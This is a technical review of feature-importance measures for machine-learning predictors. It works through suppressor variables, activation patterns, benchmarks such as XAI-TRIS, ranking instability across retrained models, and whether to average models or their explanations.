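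Decorrelated LOCO and sample weighting require that every value of a feature can occur with every combination of values of the other features. Weighting cannot correct for combinations that are absent from the data, such as pregnant men. For continuous features, Fröhlich and colleagues estimated the weights using linear regressions with normally distributed residuals, which can leave nonlinear dependence in place.

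DFI's general definition allows discrete features and combinations of feature values that cannot occur, but the formula with squared matrix entries assumes that the features are normally distributed. For other distributions, the software of Du and colleagues uses a linear map to approximate the transformation back to the original features. With this map, no importance passes between features that are dependent but uncorrelated, such as the cosine and sine of a random angle.

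## A test with a feature that helps prediction but is unrelated to the target

In Example B, the feature x2 contains only noise and is independent of the target, but the predictor needs it to cancel the same noise in x1. FIRM gives this suppressor variable zero importance, while permutation importance, LOCO and Shapley effects all give it nonzero importance. Some researchers regard zero as correct and use suppressor variables to test importance measures.

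### Suppressor variables in practice

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a suppressor in brain recordings. One channel picks up a brain signal mixed with a strong heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. A classifier can recover the brain signal by subtracting the second channel from the first, which gives both channels weights of the same size. These weights do no harm in a brain-computer interface, which only needs accurate output, but a surgeon who read them as a map of brain function might cut in the wrong place.

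Suppressors also occur in medical diagnosis. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical disease that is equally common in men and women, and a physiological marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A predictor that adjusts the marker for sex diagnoses the disease more accurately. A clinician who learns that sex is important to the predictor may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

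A suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative feature. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, x1 has a mean of 1.5 in one experimental condition and −1.5 in the other, while x2 has a mean of zero in both. Within each condition, the variances are 1.02 and 0.15 and the covariance is −0.30, so when x2 rises by 1, the noise in x1 falls by 0.30/0.15 = 2 on average. The best linear classifier cancels this noise by adding 2·x2 to x1, which gives x2 twice the weight of x1. The correlation between the output and the condition rises from 0.83 with x1 alone to 0.92.

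### The activation pattern

A classifier works backward, from the measurements to the quantity of interest. Haufe and colleagues argue that finding out where a signal appears requires a forward model, which runs from the signal to the measurements. For a linear predictor with score s, they model each feature as a multiple of the score plus noise, xj = aj·s + noise. The least-squares solution is

aj = Cov(xj, s) / Var(s).

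The values aj form the activation pattern. Since Var(s) is the same for every feature, researchers often drop it and report only the covariances. These are (1, 0) in Example B and (2.67, 0) in the example with weights 1 and 2, so the suppressor's covariance is zero in both.

To see why, split the covariance into two parts:

Cov(xj, s) = Cov(xj, y) − Cov(xj, y − s).

The first part is zero for a suppressor, because a suppressor is independent of the target y. The second part is zero for every feature if the weights come from least squares, because the errors are then uncorrelated with all the features. A penalty on the weights can make the second part nonzero. Suppose shrinkage gives the predictor s = x1 − 0.5·x2 in Example B. Its output is z + 0.5·n, which still contains half the noise, so its covariance with x2 is 0.5. The activation pattern therefore shows which features are associated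 with the predictor's output, and these can differ from the features associated with the target.

For a linear score and normally distributed features, FIRM is |Cov(xj, s)| divided by the standard deviation of xj. Apart from the sign, FIRM differs from the activation pattern only by this division, which makes it independent of the feature's units. The activation pattern depends on the units, since recording a distance in metres instead of kilometres multiplies the distance's covariance with the score by 1,000. This matters less for brain recordings, where the channels often share a unit.

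### The two-feature model

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the importance of a suppressor under many measures. In their model the target z is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the features are

x1 = z + e1 and x2 = e2.

The noise terms e1 and e2 are normal with standard deviations σ1 and σ2 and correlation c. The weights of the best classifier, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, are

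w1 = α and w2 = −α·c·σ1/σ2, with α = 1/√(1 + (c·σ1/σ2)²).

The best guess for e1 given x2 is (c·σ1/σ2)·x2, so the classifier subtracts that guess from x1 and multiplies the result by α. If c is zero, x2 doesn't help estimate the noise in x1 and gets no weight.

FIRM gives x2 zero importance for any c. When x2 = t, the expected value of x1 is (c·σ1/σ2)·t. The classifier subtracts this same amount, so the average score is zero for every t. A marginal plot, which shows the average score at each value of a feature, is a flat line for x2. The activation pattern is also zero for x2.

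Permutation importance gives x2 a value of 2α²c²σ1², because shuffling x2 makes the classifier subtract the wrong noise. SHAP with the marginal value function gives x2 its weight times its value. The conditional value function also gives x2 credit in general. x2 contributes nothing when it is added first, because the average score does not change with x2. When it is added after x1, it replaces the noise estimate based on x1 alone with a better one. SHAP averages over the two orders, so x2 gets half of that correction.

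These formulas give the following values for c = 0.8, σ1² = 0.8 and σ2² = 0.5. The SHAP values are for an input with x1 = 2 and x2 = 1.

| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Permutation importance | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| SHAP, marginal | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| SHAP, conditional | 0.82 | −0.13 |
| Activation pattern (covariance) | 0.91 | 0 |
| FIRM | 0.68 | 0 |

For the activation pattern of x1, the paper gives α·σ1²(1 − c²), which is 0.20 here. This formula appears to omit the variance of the signal z, which is 1. The full covariance is α(1 + σ1²(1 − c²)), or 0.91. The omission doesn't affect the value for x2, which is correctly zero.

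Wilming and colleagues also analyse Shapley values that divide the R² of a linear regression among its features. The suppressor gets a value of zero if the analyst keeps the full model's weights for every subset of features, but a non-zero value if the analyst refits the regression for each subset. The paper's formula makes this second value negative, but adding a feature to a refitted regression can't lower its R², so the true value is positive. The sign error comes from scaling the weights to length 1.

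The researchers warn that looking only at the top-ranked features does not solve the problem, because a suppressor's weight can be twice that of the informative feature. This is true of weights, but permutation importance always ranks x1 above x2 in this model, by a margin of 2α.

The result also affects a common test of importance measures, which removes the top-ranked features and checks how much accuracy falls. Removing the suppressor x2 makes the classifier less accurate, so a measure scores better on this test if it assigns importance to x2.

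### A benchmark with 64 pixels

A companion benchmark by Wilming and colleagues has 64 features, the pixels of an 8×8 image. The signal is two blobs, in the upper left and lower left corners, whose signs depend on the class. A distractor unrelated to the class covers the upper left and upper right corners. The upper right pixels are suppressors because they show how strong the distractor is in the upper left. Every pixel also contains correlated noise.

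The researchers generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained logistic regressions on 800 images from each. They measured how often a signal pixel ranked above a pixel without signal, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect score.

At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, and the scores of FIRM and the activation pattern approached 1. LIME and two versions of permutation importance stayed at about 0.6. LIME fits a linear model to the predictor's scores around one input and reports that model's weights. A version of SHAP that accounts for correlations scored in between. Permutation importance gave the upper right corner, which contains no signal, much more importance than the lower left corner, which contains the signal without the distractor. Its correct ranking in the two-feature model therefore does not carry over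 to models with many features.

The activation pattern's success is less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is associated with the class, and the pattern measures association with an output that nearly reproduces the class.

FIRM gave the upper left blob much less importance than the lower left one, because the distractor increases the standard deviation of the upper left pixels. A simple correlation did somewhat worse than both FIRM and the activation pattern. Wilming and colleagues say it did worse than the activation pattern because the higher standard deviation lowers a pixel's correlation with the class but not its covariance. This cannot explain why it did worse than FIRM, because the correlation between a pixel and the classifier's output ranks pixels exactly as FIRM does here. That difference probably arose because they correlated the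 pixels with the class label instead, as their discussion of the results suggests.

### XAI-TRIS

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extend the test to nonlinear problems. Their images have 64×64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, on a noisy background. There are four tasks:

- linear: the image contains a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right;
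- multiplicative: the shapes are the same, but they multiply the background instead of adding to it;
- rigid: a T or an L appears at a random position and rotation;
- exclusive-or: both shapes appear in every image, each with a positive or negative sign, and the class depends on whether the signs match.

Each task has three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs. In smoothed noise, neighbouring pixels are correlated, so the pixels around a shape reveal the noise underneath it and act as suppressors. Photographs can have a similar effect, since background pixels show the general lighting and help a predictor correct the brightness of an object.

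The researchers generated 40,000 images for each of the 12 combinations and applied 16 explanation methods to three kinds of predictor: logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. For each combination they chose a signal strength at which the predictors were at least 80% accurate. One of their scores is the share of a method's total importance that falls on the shapes. Another is based on the earth mover's distance, the average distance the importance would have to move to match the shapes.

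No method was best overall, and smoothed noise usually made the explanations worse. On the rigid and exclusive-or tasks with smoothed noise, nearly all the methods did worse than a Laplace filter, which detects edges in the image and does not use the predictor. Predictors with similar accuracy could have very different explanations. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend the activation pattern to neural networks, did well on the linear task and best on exclusive-or, but not on most other nonlinear problems.

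The rigid task used a signal strength of 0.575 with independent noise but only 0.375 with smoothed noise, so the fainter shapes may explain part of the decline between the two backgrounds. The exclusive-or task gives a cleaner comparison because it used a strength of 0.1 for both.

### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapt the activation pattern to explain single predictions of any predictor. Their method, PatternLocal, has three steps:

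1. Fit a linear model to the predictor's scores around the input, using LIME or a similar method.
2. Weight the training examples by how close they are to the input.
3. In the weighted data, compute the covariance of each feature with the linear model's output, and divide it by the variance of that output plus a small penalty.

They use the linear model's output instead of the true label because the label would explain the task, not the predictor.

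The researchers illustrate the method with three independent normal variables, s1, s2 and d. The features are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, and the class depends on the sign of s1·s2. The predictor needs x3 to remove d from the other two features, so the local linear model usually gives x3 a non-zero weight. They calculate that PatternLocal gives x3 exactly zero.

This calculation uses the covariances of the whole data set, but the method is defined with those of the weighted neighbourhood, which can be very different. For example, at an input with s1 = 2 and s2 = 1, the local weights are proportional to (1, 2, 1). If d has variance 1 and the neighbourhood is weighted by a Gaussian of standard deviation 1 around the input, PatternLocal gives the suppressor 29% as much importance as x1. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the weighted features become nearly uncorrelated and the result approaches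 the weights of the local linear model, which give the suppressor as much importance as x1. PatternLocal therefore involves a trade-off between removing suppressors and staying local.

On XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly outperformed all the other methods on the exclusive-or task with either independent or smoothed noise, and on the rigid task with independent noise. On the rigid task with smoothed noise, edge filters did as well as PatternLocal or better. In another exclusive-or experiment, the researchers kept the signal strength fixed and gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. PatternLocal remained stable while every other method got worse. This experiment provides better evidence that correlated backgrounds cause false positives than the original benchmark does.

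The researchers chose the settings of each adjustable method, including PatternLocal's neighbourhood size, by comparing explanations with the true shapes on validation images. An analyst with real data doesn't know the true shapes, so they can't tune a method this way.

PatternLocal had mixed results on a second benchmark, part of a platform for comparing explanation methods that Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) present in *EXACT*. Each brain scan in the benchmark has three to five artificial lesions, either all round or all irregular, and the predictor has to tell the two kinds apart. PatternLocal had an average earth mover's distance of 0.166, compared with 0.131 for the Laplace filter (lower is better). It had the best distance, 0.102, when Gjølbye and colleagues counted only regions with an importance above 0.9. Even then, 83% of its importance lay outside the lesions, compared with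 54% for integrated gradients, a method that averages derivatives between a baseline image and the actual one.

### Importance as association

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) formalize the view behind all these benchmarks in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Their "statistical association property" requires that a measure give a feature non-zero importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. This requirement is necessary but not sufficient for a good measure. For example, a measure that gave every feature zero importance would satisfy it.

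They argue that most uses of importance measures assume this property. A doctor who sees an irrelevant feature ranked highly may reject a sound predictor. A scientist looking for new associations may follow up a feature that has none. Someone looking for ways to change an outcome may act on a suppressor, which changes the predictor's score but not the outcome. In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a predictor may use age to adjust the reading, which makes age look like a risk factor.

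### When the second sensor fails

One reply is that the predictor does rely on the suppressor. Suppose the second sensor in Example B comes loose and records zero. The output becomes z + n, with a mean squared error of 1, which is no better than always guessing zero. If the sensor instead records unrelated noise of the same strength, the error rises to 2. Someone deciding which sensors to protect needs to know this but couldn't learn it from FIRM, which gives x2 an importance of zero.

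Haufe and colleagues question what it means for a predictor to "use" a feature. They argue that in their version of Example B, an intervention on x2 would not change the output. This is true if the intervention changes the noise at its source. For example, if a machine hums more loudly, both microphones pick up the hum and the predictor subtracts it. But if a broken cable changes only the recorded value of x2, the output does change.

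Wilming and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of all the features a predictor uses, for instance to remove the others, and that a feature's influence on the output can be useful for debugging. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what feature importance should measure, and the choice can matter legally. In the example of the disease marker, a predictor that fully corrects for sex gives men and women the same average score, but a man and a woman with the same reading get different scores. Zero importance for sex is right if a rule concerns average scores, but misleading if the rule forbids using sex at all.

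### Exclusive-or

The other reply concerns features that matter only in combination. If the target is the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, each bit alone is independent of the target. The association property therefore requires zero importance for both, although together they determine the target. A geneticist using a measure with this property would miss a pair of genes that cause a disease only in combination.

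Wilming and colleagues write that features that depend on the target only conditionally "can be of little interest in practice", but each bit in an exclusive-or is such a feature. They acknowledge that in some image tasks the information may lie entirely in the dependence between pixels, and they leave a suitable definition to future work.

The later benchmarks do not apply the requirement consistently. In the exclusive-or task of XAI-TRIS, each shape is equally likely to be positive or negative in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class. Clark and colleagues still count the pixels of both shapes as important, because they also accept features related to the target "by construction". Similarly, in the example for PatternLocal, x1 and x2 are each independent of the class, just like the suppressor x3. Under the association property, a correct explanation should give all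 three features zero importance.

A definition that includes exclusive-or bits but excludes suppressors is hard to find. Suppose the target is the exclusive-or of two bits, where the first is 1 in 60% of cases and the second is fair. The second bit alone then predicts the target correctly 60% of the time, the first alone is useless, and together they predict it perfectly. Example B has the same structure, with x1 in the role of the second bit and the suppressor x2 in the role of the first. A definition based only on which sets of features carry information about the target must therefore treat the first bit and the suppressor alike. To separate them, it must also use the dependence between features, because the suppressor is correlated with x1 while the two bits are uncorrelated.

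SAGE with marginal sampling does reflect this difference. It assigns zero importance to x2 in Example B and 0.125 to each fair exclusive-or bit. The zero does not mean that the predictor ignores x2.

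## A test with retrained models and correlated features

The suppressor tests examine one predictor at a time. Another kind of test trains the predictor several times on the same data with the same learning method, changing only the random seed, and compares the importances. If two features are strongly correlated, a predictor can rely on either of them with almost no loss of accuracy, so the feature it relies on may differ between training runs.

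### The Rashomon set

Fisher and colleagues study all the near-best models together. They fix a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε, and collect every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference model's. This collection is the Rashomon set, named after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently.

This example keeps the features of Example A but changes the target to (x1 + x2)/2 plus independent noise. The best predictor is s = (x1 + x2)/2. The predictors s = x1 and s = x2, which a lasso might produce from a small sample, each have a mean squared error only 0.05 higher. If the best predictor is the reference and ε = 0.05, the Rashomon set of linear predictors contains all three.

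Model class reliance is the range of permutation importances across the Rashomon set. Fisher and colleagues compute it with their ratio of losses, but the difference is simpler here. For a predictor with weights w1 and w2, the permutation importance of x1 is

2·w1·(0.95 − 0.9·w2).

This is 0.5 for the best predictor, 1.9 for s = x1 and 0 for s = x2. Over the whole set it ranges from about 0 to 1.9, as it does for x2.

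If the upper end of a feature's range is low, no good model in the class relies on the feature much, and an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. A high lower end means that every good model relies on it heavily. When the range is wide, good models differ in how much they rely on the feature, which Fisher and colleagues consider the correct result for correlated features. Their conditional permutation version gives a range of about 0 to 0.19 here. FIRM ranges from 0.73 to 1.17 over the same set, so by that measure x1 is substantially important in every good linear predictor.

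Fisher and colleagues used the method to study COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. They could not inspect its formula, so they took flexible kernel models that predicted the score relatively well and computed how much these models could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one good model in their class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, which is weaker than assuming that COMPAS itself belongs to the class.

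Finding the ends of the range requires searching the whole Rashomon set. Fisher and colleagues turn this search into a series of minimisation problems that are tractable for linear and kernel regression, but they leave neural networks as an open problem.

### The impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask whether a single ranking of features could serve all the models that training might produce. They want the ranking to have three properties:

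- faithful: if a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts that feature first;
- stable: the ranking is the same for every model;
- complete: the ranking decides the order of every pair of features.

They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two models disagree about which of two features is more important. Suppose one model gives x1 more importance than x2 and the other gives x2 more. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say x1. A stable ranking must then put x1 first for both models. But a faithful ranking must put x2 first for the second model, which is a contradiction.

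The researchers also verified the proof in Lean, a proof checker. Its only premise, which they call the Rashomon property, is that two such models exist for every pair of correlated features. The theorem is close to a restatement of this premise, since one ranking cannot match two models that disagree. The harder question is when good models disagree.

Caraker and colleagues use a symmetry argument. They assume that swapping x1 and x2 leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Then, for any model that gives the two features unequal importance, swapping its inputs produces another model that has the same expected loss but ranks the two features in the opposite order.

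This argument does not require correlated features, but correlation reduces the error added when a model relies too heavily on one feature. When the target is (x1 + x2)/2 plus noise, relying on x1 alone raises the mean squared error by (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the features. The increase is 0.5 for uncorrelated features and 0.05 at a correlation of 0.9.

The paper also states that the Rashomon property is inevitable for any positive correlation if the learning method has no built-in preference among features. This claim is too strong, because the proof assumes that both rankings of two features are equally likely, which requires the features to be interchangeable in the data as well. For example, if the target is 10·x1 + x2 and the correlation is 0.5, an accurate model should rank x1 first.

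### Stable scores and unstable ranks

FIRM meets the condition against arbitrary choice, but retraining can reverse its ranking of the features. The importances are (1, 0.9) for s = x1 and (0.9, 1) for s = x2, so the order reverses even though each value changes by only 0.1. With a stronger correlation of 0.999, the importances are (1, 0.999) and (0.999, 1), so the gap is smaller but the order still reverses.

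Choosing another measure does not avoid this. If swapping two features in the model and the data also swaps their importances, their order reverses between s = x1 and s = x2 unless the measure ties them. A measure can therefore assign scores without an arbitrary choice, but not a complete ranking.

By FIRM's stability bound, replacing a predictor s with s′ changes no feature's importance by more than the standard deviation of s − s′. Two features whose importances under s differ by more than twice that amount therefore keep their order under s′. With squared error, the difference between the best possible predictor and any predictor in a Rashomon set around it has a standard deviation of at most √ε, so features whose importances differ by more than 2√ε at the best predictor keep their order throughout the set.

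For example, suppose the target is (x1 + x2)/2 + 0.2·x3 plus noise, where x3 is an added independent standard normal feature. The best predictor's FIRM importances are (0.95, 0.95, 0.2). With ε = 0.05, the threshold is 0.45, so every predictor in the set ranks both x1 and x2 above x3, and only the order of x1 and x2 can vary. Permutation importance does not guarantee this ranking. It is (1.9, 0, 0.08) for s = x1 + 0.2·x3, which ranks x3 above x2, and (0, 1.9, 0.08) for s = x2 + 0.2·x3, which ranks x3 above x1.

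### The first-mover effect in boosted trees

According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), boosted trees are especially prone to concentrating importance on one of several correlated features. Boosting builds trees in sequence and fits each one to the errors left by the previous trees. If x1 and x2 carry nearly the same information, tiny numerical differences decide which one the first tree uses. If it uses x1, the tree removes part of the signal that both features carry, and the researchers hypothesise that the remaining errors slightly favour x1. Later trees then choose x1 more often, and over many trees it accumulates most of the importance.

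A simple calculation suggests the opposite. Suppose the target is x1 + x2, the two features have a correlation of 0.9, and the first step subtracts a tenth of the best straight-line fit on x1. The remaining error has a covariance of 1.71 with x1 and 1.73 with x2, so the next step should favour x2. The same happens if each tree makes a single split. Any lasting advantage for x1 must come from something else, such as deeper trees or noise in the sample.

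The experiments used a simulated group of five equally important features with correlations of 0.9. As a single boosted model gained trees, the top feature's share of the group's importance grew steadily. Averaging the importances from independently trained models with the same total number of trees kept the share flat. This shows that sequential training concentrates credit, but not that the first tree's choice is the cause. A direct test would force the first split and check whether later trees follow it.

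*The Attribution Impossibility* gives a formula for the effect, in which the feature that goes first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of each of the others. Unlike the impossibility theorem, this result needs further assumptions, which the paper calls axioms. One makes a feature's importance proportional to the number of splits that use it. Another gives the first feature T/(2 − ρ²) splits and each of the others (1 − ρ²)·T/(2 − ρ²), where T is the number of trees. Dividing the first count by the second gives the formula.

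The researchers compared the formula with the split counts of real boosted models:

| Tree depth | Ratio at correlation 0.3 | Ratio at correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.49 |
| Formula | 1.10 | 5.26 |

The formula overstates the effect at high correlation and understates it at low correlation. For trees with a single split, 1/(1 − 0.64·ρ²) fits much better. The factor of 0.64, or 2/π, is the share of a normal variable's variance that one split in the middle captures. No such correction fits the deepest trees, whose ratio is already above 2 at a correlation of 0.3. Caraker and colleagues describe these formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

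They also give the lasso an infinite ratio at any positive correlation, because they say it keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group. It doesn't always do this. With unlimited data, equal effects and a correlation below 1, the lasso has a single best solution, which gives both features the same weight. It drops one only when noise in the sample favors the other. For random forests, whose trees are trained independently, the predicted ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

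### How often rankings flip

To find out how common unstable rankings are, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets. On each one, they trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value. For every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5, they computed a flip rate, the share of models that put the pair in the less common order. They called a data set unstable if at least one pair had a flip rate above 10%, and 52 of the 77 data sets (68%) were unstable.

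A data set counts toward the 68% if it has one unstable pair, even if neither feature matters much, so the figure does not mean that 68% of rankings are unreliable. Data sets with more features also have more pairs. The proportion was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

The researchers call 68% a conservative lower bound, because a test with 20 models often misses an unstable pair. A pair whose true flip rate is exactly 10% has only a 32% chance of crossing the threshold. But the test can also count a stable pair as unstable. By the researchers' calculation, a pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. A data set with 20 such pairs, if they were independent, would have a 79% chance of being counted as unstable. So the true proportion could be higher or lower than 68%. Most of the data sets also come from a benchmark collection,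 which may not be typical of data used in practice.

Individual data sets show that correlation causes flips only when the features also have similar importance. In a well-known breast cancer data set, two measurements of tumour size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal average importances of 0.940 and 0.901. Their flip rate was 48%. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importances, and its flip rate was only 2%. In loan data from Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. In the most strongly correlated of these pairs, age was about three times as important as length of credit history.

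Part of the instability in the breast cancer data arose because each seed also changed the split between training and test examples. With a fixed split, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

Flips can affect individual decisions too. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features, the researchers trained 25 models and looked up the main reason for each rejection. For 43% of the rejected applicants, the main reason depended on which model was used.

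The problem remains with conditional SHAP values when two features are interchangeable, because the symmetry argument applies to conditional values too. If the features have different effects, it is unclear how large the difference must be for conditional values to remove the problem. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the coefficients, the flip rate is 48% in one of the paper's simulations and zero in another. The experiments used a software option that, as the researchers acknowledge, does not compute conditional SHAP values exactly.

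### Averaging explanations

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. In their method, DASH, an analyst trains M models independently, computes each feature's importance in every model, and averages the results. If the gap in importance between two features has mean Δ and standard deviation σ across models, the averaged gap has standard deviation σ/√M. Keeping the flip rate below 5% then takes about 2.71·σ²/Δ² models.

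If two features are exactly interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough to rank them reliably. Averaging over more models makes the gap smaller, but it remains equally likely to favour either feature. The analyst therefore needs a rule for declaring ties. The researchers divide the averaged gap by its standard error and treat the order as unreliable if the result is below 1.96.

Their headline result, a flip rate below 1% after averaging 25 models, comes from simulated data with four groups of five correlated features. Their other tests were less favourable. In a second simulation, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate from 16–19% to 3–4%. In credit-card data from Taiwan, the average flip rate after averaging was 4%, but the flip rate for two successive monthly bills was still 16%.

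For worst perimeter and worst area in the breast cancer data, the flip rate was still 30% with 25 models. The researchers report that it fell to zero with 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so there was only one possible average and the rate had to be zero. By their formula, this pair needs about 120 models.

*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* tests a more elaborate version of DASH. This version trains 200 models with varied settings. Each tree can use only a random 10% to 50% of the features, which forces different models to rely on different features from a correlated group. The method then discards inaccurate models, selects up to 30 that use the features differently, and averages their SHAP values.

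The researchers measured how well the rankings from repeated runs agreed, where 1 means identical rankings. In simulated data with correlations of 0.9, agreement was about 0.977 for DASH, 0.958 for the best single model and 0.938 for one very large boosted model. Averaging over random seeds did as well as DASH, which suggests that independent training matters more than DASH's elaborate selection. The differences were larger on the breast cancer data, where agreement was 0.925 for DASH, 0.862 for averaging over seeds and 0.376 for the best single model.

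### Averaging models first

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, recommend the opposite order. They average the predictions of several models and then compute importances once, for the combined predictor. They want to estimate the importances that the best possible predictor would have, so a stable ranking is not enough if it is wrong.

Their argument is easiest to follow for LOCO, the rise in loss after retraining without a feature. A trained predictor's excess risk is the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss. Apart from sampling error, the error of LOCO is the excess risk of the reduced predictor minus that of the full one. Averaging the predictions of many models reduces the excess risk because their individual errors partly cancel, whereas averaging their LOCO values removes random variation but leaves the average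 excess risk unchanged.

In the example with target (x1 + x2)/2, the true LOCO value of x1 is 0.0475. Suppose half of the trained models are s = x1 and the other half s = x2, while the predictors retrained without x1 are optimal. Every full model has an excess risk of 0.05, so every estimate is 0.0475 − 0.05 = −0.0025. Averaging a thousand such estimates still gives −0.0025. If we first average the full models' predictions, we get (x1 + x2)/2, which has no excess risk, and LOCO gives the correct value.

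Paillard and colleagues derive a formula for the size of the improvement. Averaging the predictions of B models whose outputs have correlation r multiplies the error by r + (1 − r)/B. For ten models and r = 0.5, the factor is 0.55. The formula holds only if any error that all the models share is equally large with and without the feature, because averaging cannot remove shared errors.

The argument also applies to SAGE, but much less to conditional permutation, which compares a predictor's loss before and after redrawing a feature. The same excess risk appears in both losses, so it cancels. In the example, x1 has a conditional permutation importance of 0.095 with either order of averaging.

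Paillard and colleagues extend this conclusion to ordinary permutation importance, but the cancellation can fail when features are correlated. Here, averaging the explanations gives x1 an importance of 0.95, while averaging the models gives 0.5. The 0.45 gap arises because shuffling x1 raises the mean squared distance between each model and the best predictor from 0.05 to 0.5.

In experiments with neural networks and random forests on standard simulated problems, averaging models before explaining them gave more accurate LOCO and SAGE values than averaging their explanations. It also separated relevant from irrelevant features better and ranked features more consistently across different parts of the data. Averaging explanations sometimes had lower variance, but its larger bias outweighed this. The features in the three main problems were either independent or had correlations of only 0.3,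 so these experiments provide little evidence about features that are nearly copies of each other.

The researchers also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 UK Biobank participants. The combined predictor explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for its ten component models. Explaining the combined predictor and averaging the component models' explanations both gave high importance to well-known proteins such as leptin. Explaining the combined predictor also identified two insulin-related proteins whose importance in the averaged explanations was hard to distinguish from zero. The component models had deliberately varied settings, including very high learning rates, and some were probably poor. DASH would have discarded inaccurate models first, so the experiment does not compare directly with DASH.

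Caraker and colleagues argue against an earlier recommendation by Paillard and others to explain a single large ensemble, citing the poor stability of their own very large boosted model. But that model builds its trees in sequence, whereas Paillard and colleagues average separately trained models, so the result is not evidence against averaging models before explaining them.

If the value function and background data are fixed, SHAP values are linear in the predictor, so averaging the signed SHAP values of several models gives the SHAP values of their averaged prediction. The DASH procedure in the first-mover paper averages signed values, so it explains an averaged model. The version in *The Attribution Impossibility* takes absolute values before averaging, so its results can differ from an explanation of the averaged model when a feature raises the prediction in one model and lowers it in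 another.

The order of averaging also makes no difference to FIRM in the example, since both orders give (0.95, 0.95). In general, the FIRM importance of an averaged predictor is at most the average of the individual predictors' importances, by the triangle inequality.

Neither approach explains a particular model already in use. If a bank uses the formula s = x1 to reject an applicant, an average over s = x1 and s = x2 describes what the bank's training procedure tends to produce, not the formula the bank used. Caraker and colleagues suggest that when an explanation has to be about one model, analysts should report that model's own importances with a warning that they may change after retraining.

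## How the measures compare on the demands

The table below compares the main measures on the four conditions, with separate universality columns for predictors and features. If a measure needs a target, its entry applies when the target is the predictor's own output. "Through interactions" means that correlation can affect the importances only if the predictor is not a sum of separate functions of the inputs.

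| Measure | Any predictor | Any function of the input | Ignores rescaling | No arbitrary choice | Uses dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRM | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Correlation Impact Ratio (2025) | yes | yes | yes, for positive factors | yes in Example A | yes |
| Friedman's index | smooth ones | no | yes | no | through interactions |
| Spread of partial dependence | yes | no | yes | no | through interactions |
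| Permutation importance | yes | no | yes | no | through interactions |
| Decorrelated LOCO | yes | no | yes | no | through interactions |
| SAGE, marginal | yes | no | yes | no | for features in use |
| Conditional permutation | yes | no, always zero | yes | yes | yes |
| LOCO | yes, by refitting | no, always zero | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley effects, conditional | yes | as an added column | yes | yes | yes |
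| MCI | yes | as an added column | yes | yes | yes |
| DFI | yes | as an added column | after standardising | yes, for normal features | yes |

Nearly all the measures work with any predictor and are unaffected by rescaling the features, so these demands no longer help an analyst choose between them. The exceptions are Friedman's index, which needs a predictor with useful derivatives, and DFI, which depends on the features' units unless the analyst standardises the features first.

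Few measures can score an arbitrary function of the input. FIRM and the Correlation Impact Ratio can, because they need only the function's values and the predictor's scores. Shapley effects, MCI and DFI can treat the function as an extra column, but the new column may change the importance of the existing columns.

The next table gives the importances of (x1, x2) in the two worked examples.

| Measure | A, s = x1 | A, s = (x1 + x2)/2 | B, s = x1 − x2 |
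|---|---|---|---|
| FIRM | (1, 0.9) | (0.95, 0.95) | (0.71, 0) |
| Correlation Impact Ratio (2025) | (1, 0.99) | (0.999, 0.999) | (0.94, 0.5) |
| Friedman's index | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.41, 1) |
| Spread of partial dependence | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.41, 1) |
| Permutation importance | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (4, 2) |
| Decorrelated LOCO | (1, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) | (2, 1) |
| SAGE, marginal | (1, 0) | (0.475, 0.475) | (1, 0) |
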